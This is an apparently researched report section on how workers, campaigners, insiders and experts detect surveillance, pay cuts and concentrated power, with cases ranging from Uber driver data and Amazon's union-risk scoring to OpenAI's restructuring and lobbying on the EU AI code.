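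The finding that 41% of shoppers earn less does not by itself show that the new pay rule was harsh, because a rule that scattered payments at random around the old level would leave about half of all shoppers slightly worse off. The size of the losses and the shifts that paid below the minimum wage matter more. Shoppers who had lost money also had more reason to take part, and the statement on the tool's web page, *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0*, that the new model "often pays workers much less" may have attracted volunteers who already thought so.

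### How many jobs it takes to see a cut

Pooling helps because pay varies from job to job, and this variation can hide a cut. Suppose a courier's pay averages $20 a job with a standard deviation of $8, meaning that many jobs pay around $12 or $28. The company then cuts pay by 10%, or $2. The courier wants an 80% chance of detecting a real cut of that size, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a change when there isn't one. The standard formula for the number of jobs needed in each period is:

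*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation ($8) and δ is the change to detect ($2). The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 2 × 7.84 × 64 / 4, or about 250 jobs before the cut and 250 after it.

| Size of the cut | Jobs needed in each period | One worker doing 40 jobs a month | 50 such workers pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
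| 20% ($4) | 63 | about 7 weeks | 1 day |
| 10% ($2) | 251 | over 6 months | 4 days |
| 5% ($1) | 1,004 | over 2 years | 15 days |

A lone courier would need more than a year of records, half from before the pay cut, to detect a cut that 50 couriers could find in about a week of work. Halving the cut quadruples the number of jobs needed, so small, repeated cuts are the hardest for one person to detect. By the time she had enough records, the company might have changed the pay formula again.

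The calculation assumes that the couriers know when the pay rule changed, that pay on one job doesn't help predict pay on the next, and that pay varies as much after the change as before. It also assumes that the mix of jobs stays the same. Suppose half of all jobs are short and pay $14 on average, and half are long and pay $26. If short jobs grow to two-thirds of all jobs, average pay falls from $20 to $18. This looks like a 10% pay cut, although the company pays the same as before for each kind of job.

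Adding more couriers doesn't solve this problem if everyone's records come from the same four days. A public holiday or a week of rain would affect them all, and the group may mistake the effect for a new pay rule. Couriers who pool their records should therefore collect them over several weeks, even when a few days would satisfy the formula, and compare jobs of similar length.

The Shipt tool avoided most of these difficulties because shoppers knew the old pay formula. The tool could compare each payment with what the same order would have paid before, so it didn't matter whether orders had become smaller. If the gaps between old and new pay had a standard deviation of $3, a single shopper could detect a $2 cut with about 18 jobs, or roughly two weeks' work. Shoppers in the Coworker.org data contributed about 30 records each on average. Knowing the old formula therefore helped these workers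 more than several dozen extra volunteers would have, and a company could make a pay cut harder to detect by keeping workers from knowing its formula.

### Uber drivers and the fare they could no longer see

Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare from its British drivers, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce "dynamic pricing" in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that Uber has only partly disclosed. Drivers' weekly statements stopped showing what passengers had paid, so drivers could no longer calculate Uber's share from them. Some drivers asked their passengers instead, and one learned that a woman had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Uber has since barred drivers from asking.

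In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) spent two years testing such suspicions with data. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. British data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and drivers authorised the non-profit to do this for them. The data came from 258 drivers and covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

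Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The files contained no identifier linking a passenger's fare to the driver's payment for the same trip, so the researchers had to match the two by time. In a later session, they showed 15 drivers simple charts and asked what was worth measuring. The drivers suspected that Uber was taking more than 25%, that they were waiting longer between jobs, and that the app might send less work to people who turned trips down.

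| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |

Pay fell by 3% using Uber's definition of working time, which runs from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. It fell by 14% if working time also includes the time drivers spend logged in and ready to work, as an employment tribunal ruled and the Supreme Court upheld in 2021. Both figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for fuel, insurance and other costs. Drivers were right about waiting, as in most months since 2023 they spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

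They were also partly right about Uber's share. The typical share had risen, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, though on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. A company spokesman had said that very high shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for years, and the mean supports him. But Binns and colleagues found that Uber generally took a larger percentage of higher fares, so averaging the percentages understates its share of the total that passengers paid. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

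The researchers estimate that what Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on a trip, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 in the two years to February 2022 to £11.70 from March 2023 onwards. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, it explains much of the rise, because British retail prices increased by roughly a quarter between the two periods.

Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year on either side of the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. If pay had moved at random, about 57 would have earned less, so this result is harder to attribute to chance than Shipt's 41%. Something else that affected every driver could still explain it. Drivers blamed a recruitment drive that had put thousands of new cars on the road, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the new pricing. The sample was also small compared with Uber's 100,000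 British drivers, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to volunteer.

There is only weak evidence for the suspicion that the app punishes drivers for refusing trips. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more of the trips they were offered, but the difference was not large, and accepting more trips could raise hourly pay simply by reducing waiting time.

Drivers had also complained that they could no longer predict what a trip would pay. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips, with more than 60 details about each, and tested them on a later year's. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 failed completely on 2023. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 on 2024, so the new pricing had patterns that drivers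 might eventually learn. However, a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, so some of the 2022 model's failure may be due to the model rather than the change in pricing. Even so, drivers who had spent years learning which trips were worth taking probably found that knowledge less useful in 2023.

Uber's control of the records limited what the drivers could find out. In February 2022, the passenger fare in the records stopped matching what passengers had paid, and the separate commission entries disappeared. This change coincided with Uber's response to the Supreme Court judgment and left the researchers unable to calculate Uber's share for a whole year. Getting the data often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers a weekly average of its share, but not its share of each trip.

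### Workers with nobody to compare notes with

Both groups had thousands of colleagues doing the same job through the same app, but nannies, cleaners and carers in private homes often have none. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the United Kingdom about smart cameras and speakers that use AI. Some of these cameras can recognise people, detect crying or draw conclusions about behaviour, and workers may not know which functions an employer has turned on.

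The researchers used the interviews to build a threat model, a computer security method for setting out what someone needs to protect, who might harm it and how, and what defences exist. Security experts usually write these models for an average user. This one starts from people who work in a home where someone else chooses the devices and settings, and who also manage devices in their own homes.

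The researchers' most distinctive finding was that the model should count employment agencies as adversaries. Earlier models had concentrated on the employer and the device, but domestic workers described vague contracts, little training and agencies that took the employer's side in disputes. Workers also risked having their profiles remain in a household's system after they left. A security engineer testing the camera would have had no reason to ask about the agency's contract, so the finding about agencies is a good example of affected people identifying a structural problem.

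It is weaker evidence of how common these problems are. He and colleagues recruited people who already used AI devices both at work and at home, mostly through Facebook groups and university mailing lists. They reported the threats workers perceived and did not check what each device recorded. Because participants understood "AI" differently, the interviewers asked about functions, such as whether a camera could tell a person from a pet. Many workers can answer that question more reliably than they can say whether their employer uses AI.

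The researchers pooled the records because the workers had little chance to do it themselves. Domestic workers may depend on one employer for income, housing and sometimes permission to stay in the country, so they can lose all three by complaining. A shared database would need their names or enough detail to prove the records were real, and in a household with one nanny, even an anonymous report identifies her. Evidence that relies on volunteers is likely to miss people in this position, although they may have lost more bargaining power than those who take part.

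### Monitoring that employers don't disclose

In April 2026 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, released a survey of more than 1,200 workers. About half said their employers were already using AI, and 94% said workers should be told if AI is monitoring them. Only 7% said their employer had disclosed such monitoring. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, presented this as a wide gap between what workers want and what they get, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026).

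The survey was the AFL-CIO's own research, and the federation used it to campaign for legal limits on AI at work, so its wording may have favoured that case. Some of the other 93% have employers who secretly monitor them with AI, while others aren't monitored with AI at all. The survey can't show how many are in each group, because workers can't report a system they have never been told about.

Outsiders who ask run into the same problem. Li Andersson, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, visited Amazon warehouses in Poland and Germany with the parliament's employment committee. In *Andersson*, the Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset quotes her as saying that it had been practically impossible to get proper information about the monitoring systems, and that workers didn't know what data the company collected or why.

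Workers can describe the monitoring they see. An Amazon delivery driver, writing in Truthout's *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, described in detail a windscreen camera that tracks drivers' eyes and yawns, and an app that compares each delivery with a target time. A few such accounts from different depots would establish how the system works, but they would not have revealed Atlas, a tool Amazon used to estimate how likely each of its warehouses was to unionise.

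Atlas came to light through a legal dispute in Canada rather than through warehouse workers' own experience. The union Unifor had won recognition at an Amazon warehouse outside Vancouver, and complained to British Columbia's Labour Relations Board that the company was obstructing negotiations. The tribunal's powers meant Amazon had to hand over internal documents. Unifor gave them to the American news site Truthout, whose article *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* described them in autumn 2026. The British press followed in October, and by early November LabourStart's *Artificial Intelligence, Workers and Unions*, a digest of union news, listed further coverage in Computer Weekly.

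The documents date from 2024 and describe a model that combines "hundreds of data points", including injuries, staff turnover, local minimum wages, the temperature in the building, and what workers write on an internal message board and on Reddit. Atlas uses them to score each warehouse from 100 to 900, where a lower score means a higher risk of union activity, and sorts the warehouses into five tiers. Managers also log events such as workers signing union cards and grade them by severity. Sixteen warehouses were in the highest-risk tier. At one of them, on Staten Island in New York, the leading complaints included bathroom breaks, rest breaks and temperature.

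Amazon was therefore pooling records too. A worker who complained about the heat would know that a few colleagues agreed with her, but her managers could see how many people had complained, whether the number was rising and how her site compared with others. A union organiser would want the same information but would have to ask workers to volunteer it, which Amazon did not need to do.

For *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses*, Breese (2026) spoke to Garfield Hylton, who works near Coventry at one of the two British sites in the top tier. He had long known that Amazon logged every scan he made and every pause between scans, but he didn't know about Atlas until his union, the GMB, told him. The GMB had lost a recognition vote at the site by 28 votes in July 2024, the year the documents date from. No evidence has emerged that Atlas affected the result.

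An Amazon spokesperson told Breese that Atlas worked only at site level, did not track individuals' opinions or union membership, and helped the company see where staff needed support. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Accused of Using AI to Predict Which Warehouses May Unionise* reports that Amazon has also said it no longer uses the name Atlas and does not currently use the system in the United Kingdom. Nobody outside the company knows how accurate the scores were or what managers did with them. The documents show that Amazon assessed sites for union risk, but they are much weaker evidence that the assessments stopped anyone from organising.

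Earlier discoveries of this kind followed a similar route:

- *Union-tracking software:* A confidential memo leaked to the news site Recode revealed Amazon's plans for software to track unions.
- *Whole Foods:* Documents and at least five people with knowledge of the matter told Business Insider that the Amazon-owned grocery chain scored its 510 stores for union risk, as Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* recounts.
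- *Private Facebook groups:* Amnesty International cites internal documents, published by Vice News in 2020, which showed that Amazon had secretly monitored groups where its delivery drivers talked, partly to learn of planned strikes.

Leaks and court cases depend on luck, so these cases can't show how many employers have similar systems. They do suggest that one person with access to the plans, such as a manager or an engineer, is more likely to reveal hidden monitoring than a thousand warehouse workers.

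Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, looked for recurring ways in which employers use technology against union campaigns. They collected 142 documents about campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, including workers' accounts, legal filings and leaked papers, and found four tactics:

- *Surveillance* lets managers watch for organising.
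- *Spacing* keeps workers apart.
- *Screaming* floods them with the employer's message.
- *Scabbing* uses technology to replace people who strike. During a strike by graduate workers at Boston University in 2024, for example, a dean suggested that lecturers could use generative AI for some of the strikers' teaching work.

The researchers identified 33 instances of surveillance across the three campaigns, more than of any other tactic. All four tactics appeared in every campaign. The researchers dropped a fifth, stalling, because they found it clearly only at Amazon. This supports the view that the tactics aren't specific to one company. But several of the researchers are labour activists, the first author helped to organise the Boston University campaign, and they did not look for the employers' side. They also chose campaigns in which reporters had already described technology playing a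 large part, so the paper can't show how often employers use it.

Keeping workers apart matters most for the claim that they can spot a loss of power, because they start pooling records by talking to each other. Shipt's shoppers and Uber's drivers had lost contact with any human manager, but they could still reach one another. An employer who reduces that contact also makes workers less likely to notice the next change.

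### Mapping cameras beside the road

Surveillance is easier to document when the equipment stands in public. Automatic licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and store the plate, place and time, so police can look up where a car has been. Flock Safety, a leading American supplier, said in 2025 that more than 5,000 communities used its technology. A police department that buys the cameras to find stolen cars can also let other departments search its records. Each town's decision may be sensible on its own, but together these decisions create a network that no one voted for and that can track a driver across much of the country.

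Will Freeman, a software engineer, noticed the cameras on a long drive to Alabama and in 2024 started DeFlock, a website where volunteers map them. Volunteers mark the position and direction of each camera they see on OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit. In early 2025, Flock sent Freeman a letter demanding that he stop using its name, and he refused. By the end of that year, volunteers had mapped tens of thousands of cameras.

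Mistakes in such a map, such as a traffic sensor recorded as a plate reader, are fairly easy to correct because anyone can go and look. Volunteers also risk less than a warehouse worker, since most of them don't depend on the police for their income. The map's gaps are mostly places where nobody has looked, so a blank area is weak evidence that no devices are there.

The police's own search logs showed who was searching the camera records, which a map of cameras can't show. Researchers obtained the logs from Danville, Illinois, through a public records request. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that they contained more than 4,000 searches by local and state police, from many parts of the country, that appeared to be for federal immigration enforcement. Many residents had supported or tolerated the cameras as a tool against local crime. The logs were also a kind of pooled record,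 since one town's files held searches by many departments.

Several councils then gave up their cameras. Austin, Texas, let its contract lapse in June 2025. Oak Park, Illinois, voted in August to end its contract, and nearby Evanston followed later that month, after state officials found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. Sedona, Arizona, ended its contract in September.

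It is hard to say how much the map contributed to this. Many residents first learned from it that their town had cameras, and it gave them evidence to take to council meetings. But the reasons councils gave were mostly about who could use the data, and that had come out through the logs and the state's inquiry. Most towns with the cameras kept them. A council can end only its own contract, so a driver from Evanston is still recorded when she passes a camera in a town that kept its cameras.

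## Concentrated power and institutional capture: what outsiders and insiders detected

Direct experience is least useful for spotting concentrated power and captured institutions. A resident can photograph a roadside camera and a courier can keep her pay records, but hardly anyone sees a company rewrite its charter or a lobbyist comment on a draft rule, and the effects on daily life may take years to arrive. Most of the people who have detected these problems knew how to read legal documents, had contacts on the inside, or worked at the company involved.

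### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to any profits left after investors' returns reached a cap.

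In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Under the plan OpenAI set out that December, the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in reaction to the news (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). By then, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was estimating how much the nonprofit stood to give up. Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, and he put this premium at $30 billion or more, The Markup (2025) reports. Reporters and a professional advocate had therefore spotted the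 problem, and a regulator had acted on it, before the two best-known groups of challengers wrote to the authorities.

One was a coalition of Californian charities led by the San Francisco Foundation, a grant-maker, and LatinoProsperity. In January 2025 it asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in. San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) cites newspaper reports and OpenAI's announcement among its evidence. In April more than fifty organisations, some of them labour groups, filed a formal petition. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accuses OpenAI of allowing charitable assets to be "diverted for private profit". The petitioners wanted Bonta to halt the conversion until he had valued the assets and directed OpenAI to transfer their full value to independent nonprofits.

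The same month, ten former OpenAI employees, backed by three Nobel laureates, asked both attorneys general to block the plan. Page Hedley, who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, told reporters he worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created" (Associated Press, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*).

The two groups wanted different remedies. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025) that "we are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit". His coalition would have let OpenAI become an ordinary company if it paid a fair price, and nonprofits like the coalition's members might have received some of the money. But no payment would have given the public control over the technology. The former employees wanted the nonprofit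 to stay in charge, so they came closer to identifying a risk of concentrated power.

OpenAI replied in May, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the coalition's petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Rivals, who may want more power themselves, also objected to the conversion. Meta pushed back against it, and Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, sued to stop it. California declined to join his lawsuit because it did not see how the case served the public interest, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

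### What the attorneys general required, and what they left out

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and the attorneys general cleared a revised plan in October. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets these conditions, among others:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
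- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company or to a new company mission.

In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Hedley and allied lawyers and campaigners judged the resulting structure much better than the December proposal but much weaker on control than the structure it replaced.

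| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the cap | Reportedly about 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

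The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion, compared with the $30 billion under discussion in January. Some of this increase came from OpenAI's growth, since a 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion. At that value, a 9–19% stake would have been worth about $45–95 billion, so the nonprofit also negotiated a larger share. But it gave up its claim to profits above the cap. Outsiders can't tell whether it came out ahead, because OpenAI has not published the details of the cap or the warrant.

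Several weaknesses remained. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the two bodies were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles" (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*). A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides which ones are, as *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* also notes. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory".

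The campaigners also found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year. A September 2024 document that OpenAI has not released appears to set out the safety committee's full powers. Outsiders could tell from the agreement that this document existed, but not how much power it gave the committee.

California also had trouble finding out what was happening inside the company. Its memorandum records that the attorney general relied "solely" on information from OpenAI, while Delaware hired its own lawyers and financial advisers. The conditions also reflect the limits of charity law, which covers the nonprofit's assets and mission but largely leaves out OpenAI's dependence on other firms. Alongside the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025), but California's conditions don't mention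 Microsoft. The two companies' mutual dependence is the kind that Kilian's feedback loops describe, and neither group of challengers had made it their main concern.

Being affected does little to explain who raised the alarm. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, and for OpenAI that is all of humanity. Everyone was therefore affected, but very few people noticed. The San Francisco Foundation and its allies could draw on California's experience in the 1990s, when the state required nonprofit health insurers to preserve their charitable assets for the public before becoming for-profit companies. The former employees and their lawyers worked from corporate filings, OpenAI's blog posts, and chief executive Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. These were all public, but few people would have known which old promises to check. Hedley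 had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, so, like the older Mexican fishers, he remembered an earlier state to compare with the present.

The campaigners also regretted that the duty to put the mission first did not explicitly cover lobbying, which a powerful company could use to weaken the rules meant to restrain it.

### Industry access to Europe's AI code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Independent experts led the drafting, and almost 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part.

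Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, and the German organisation LobbyControl examined the process in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), using interviews with participants and lobbying papers. They reported that large model developers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had dedicated workshops with the experts in charge. Other participants mostly joined large online meetings, where they could type questions and vote on which should be answered. They argued that the developers' access helped them weaken the text. By the third draft, for example, assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination was optional for companies.

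The unequal access is better established than its effect on the code. The AI Act itself gives model developers a special place in the drafting because they have to follow the code, and it gives civil society only a supporting role. Meta refused to sign the final version, which suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted. But concentration of power is not among the four risks that the code requires developers to always assess, which are help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

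A campaigner in one of the online meetings could tell from experience that she had little chance to speak. To learn how much better Google's access was, someone had to collect other people's accounts and read the companies' papers. Corporate Europe Observatory has done this work for years, often by asking EU institutions for records of their meetings with lobbyists. It is independent of the companies it investigates, but it campaigns against corporate lobbying and has reason to look hardest for evidence of influence.

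For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mostly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the policy agenda | 15 |
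| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts show which channels the experts thought of, so they are a poor guide to how much each one changes policy. Lobbying leaves a record of meetings and letters, but an official who admires a famous founder may not notice that this affects her judgement, and neither may a colleague who shares her admiration. Deference could therefore matter more than its place in the table suggests. The experts had an advantage over the public because they had seen policymaking up close, but 17 people can describe only part of what happens in Washington.

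### What experts and the public rank highly

Experts already rank concentrated power among their main concerns about AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "power centralization" scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity, just below the highest score of 3.49. Experts put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18%, or 11% if governments and organisations took cost-effective precautions. Their definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, and a global collapse of democracy. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

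The panel was large but not very varied. Of the experts whose region is known, 79% were in North America or Europe, and only two (0.9%) were in Africa. About 69% worked at universities or other research organisations, and 4% at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The experts judged users and affected people the most vulnerable to AI risks, but panel members needed two years in a relevant role, such as AI governance, or three substantial research contributions. A shop steward with twenty years in a warehouse would probably not have qualified. The study also relied partly on volunteers, who may worry more about AI than their colleagues.

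A smaller European panel reached a similar view. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, researchers, campaigners and business people in mid-2024. Concentration of power was their most common concern for democratic societies, at 55%, ahead of disinformation at 46%. About 22 people answered, so 55% is only about 12 people. The panel thought greater citizen participation in AI governance was desirable but unlikely.

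The public and experts differ more in how high they rate AI risks than in how they rank them. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared how 400 registered US voters and 120 AI researchers rated 18 risks. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts again saw less risk, and also more benefit.

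The voters' answers also linked risks that the experts treated as more separate. For example, voters who thought monopolisation likely also tended to expect other social and economic harms. The public may have a better sense of how structural risks worsen one another, or some voters may have been more pessimistic than others and given every risk a high rating. Neither survey asked people to identify a particular case of concentrated power, so these results measure concern more than the ability to detect risks.

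An earlier exercise let the public add its own concerns. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans chose repeatedly between pairs of statements about making AI safe. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including the five most popular, and the organisers wrote the rest. Statements about oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above those about any specific risk. Misuse was the highest-ranked risk, and the fear of excessive regulation came last.

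These participants did not name concentrated power, but they asked who would be in charge. Six of them later met OpenAI staff. One worried that governments and others would come to rely on AI because it made better decisions, until people lost control of their lives. "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot," the participant said. The participant had no evident specialist training, but this worry is close to the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described two years later.

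The exercise also shows how an organiser can limit what people report. The Collective Intelligence Project wanted results that could guide tests of AI models, and its moderators removed statements they could not act on, such as the view that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. A developer can't turn that objection into a model test, but a body looking for structural risks would want to know how many people share it, and why.

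### Unions with something at stake

Trade unions should be good at noticing shifts in power, but their members also need work. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the construction of data centres until Congress passed safeguards. National Nurses United and unions of flight attendants and university professors supported it. The nurses' co-president called the growth of AI data centres a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights.

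The building trades took the other side, according to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. The electrical workers' union gave its members a message to post online warning that bans on data centres "would eliminate good-paying union jobs". In Michigan, where many residents opposed a 1.4-gigawatt site for Oracle and OpenAI, the president of the national building trades federation attended the groundbreaking ceremony.

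Both sides could be right about the facts. Electricians would get jobs, though an adviser to Sanders doubted that these would last, and the same buildings could also increase the power of the companies that own them. Few nurses expect to get this work, so they lose little by opposing it, while electricians have a reason to leave concerns about corporate power to others. Electricians asked about data centres might therefore not mention any structural risk, and nurses might not mention the jobs, so an investigator who asked only one group could miss one or the other.

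Liz Shuler leads the AFL-CIO, which includes many of these unions, and has had to speak for both. In April 2026 she appeared beside Sanders and called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous", Futurism reports. In June she said that AI needed guardrails but that a moratorium was the wrong way to get them. The two statements are compatible, but her members' interests probably influenced which remedy she could support.

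Money from AI companies creates a more direct conflict. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, which has about 1.8 million members, announced a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said its share was $10 million over five years, with $8 million in cash and the rest in kind. The total is about $13 per member, which is small for a union of that size but large for a training programme. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said the academy would put teachers "in the driver's seat".

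Some members disagreed. Lois Weiner, an activist in teachers' unions, objected that the leadership had made the decision without an informed debate among members. Trevor Griffey, a labour historian and an officer in one of the union's Californian branches, said that the national union had since focused too much on helping teachers adapt to AI and too little on building their power. Their situation resembles that of Gaventa's miners, whose union had stopped looking for the losses that mattered most.

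The comparison is limited, because Weingarten also appeared with Sanders in April 2026 and called on Congress to ensure that people, not chatbots, were in charge of society. The funding evidently didn't stop her from speaking out. It may have affected the union less visibly, for example in which questions its training covers, and ordinary members would be more likely than outsiders to notice that.

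### What employees of AI companies have flagged

Employees of AI companies may be the only people able to spot some dangers, such as a secret attempt to seize power with AI. But they depend on their employer for income and often own shares in it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction and argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They also pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal, as is often true of structural risks.

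The letter described a general problem with few particulars. Former employees were more specific about OpenAI's restructuring, because they could compare the plan with what the company had told them. In April 2025, twelve of them asked the court in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief saying that OpenAI had cited the nonprofit's control when recruiting staff. Journalists could have found the corporate filings, but only recruits could describe what the company had promised them.

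Employees have raised concerns about surveillance too. From 2024 a group of Microsoft workers campaigned against the company's contracts with the Israeli military. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. That August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud. They used leaked company documents and interviews with people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. In September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services after finding evidence that supported parts of the report.

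The campaigning workers had worried about the right contracts, but the details came from leaks. Most Microsoft employees, like outsiders, could not see what a customer stored. The people whose calls were recorded were even less likely to know where the recordings were kept. Access to the right documents therefore mattered more than working for the company or being affected by the surveillance.

Military use caused another dispute in February 2026, when the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting those limits. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the department. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March, saying the company should have deliberated longer over surveillance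 without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation. The main facts were already public, so the employees added judgement more than new information, though their judgement carries some weight because they know what the models can do.

Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* reports that US tech workers have also been forming and joining unions, which could make it safer for them to speak out. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox's story. Former employees' silence before then is weak evidence that they had nothing to report.

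Employees may also sincerely take the company's side. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its remaining power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone. Many employees owned shares they expected to sell soon at a high price, but they may also have had good reasons to distrust a board that had explained itself poorly. Either way, a survey of employees that week would probably have found more alarm about the nonprofit's power than about Altman's.

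## Whether the harms people report lead to catastrophe

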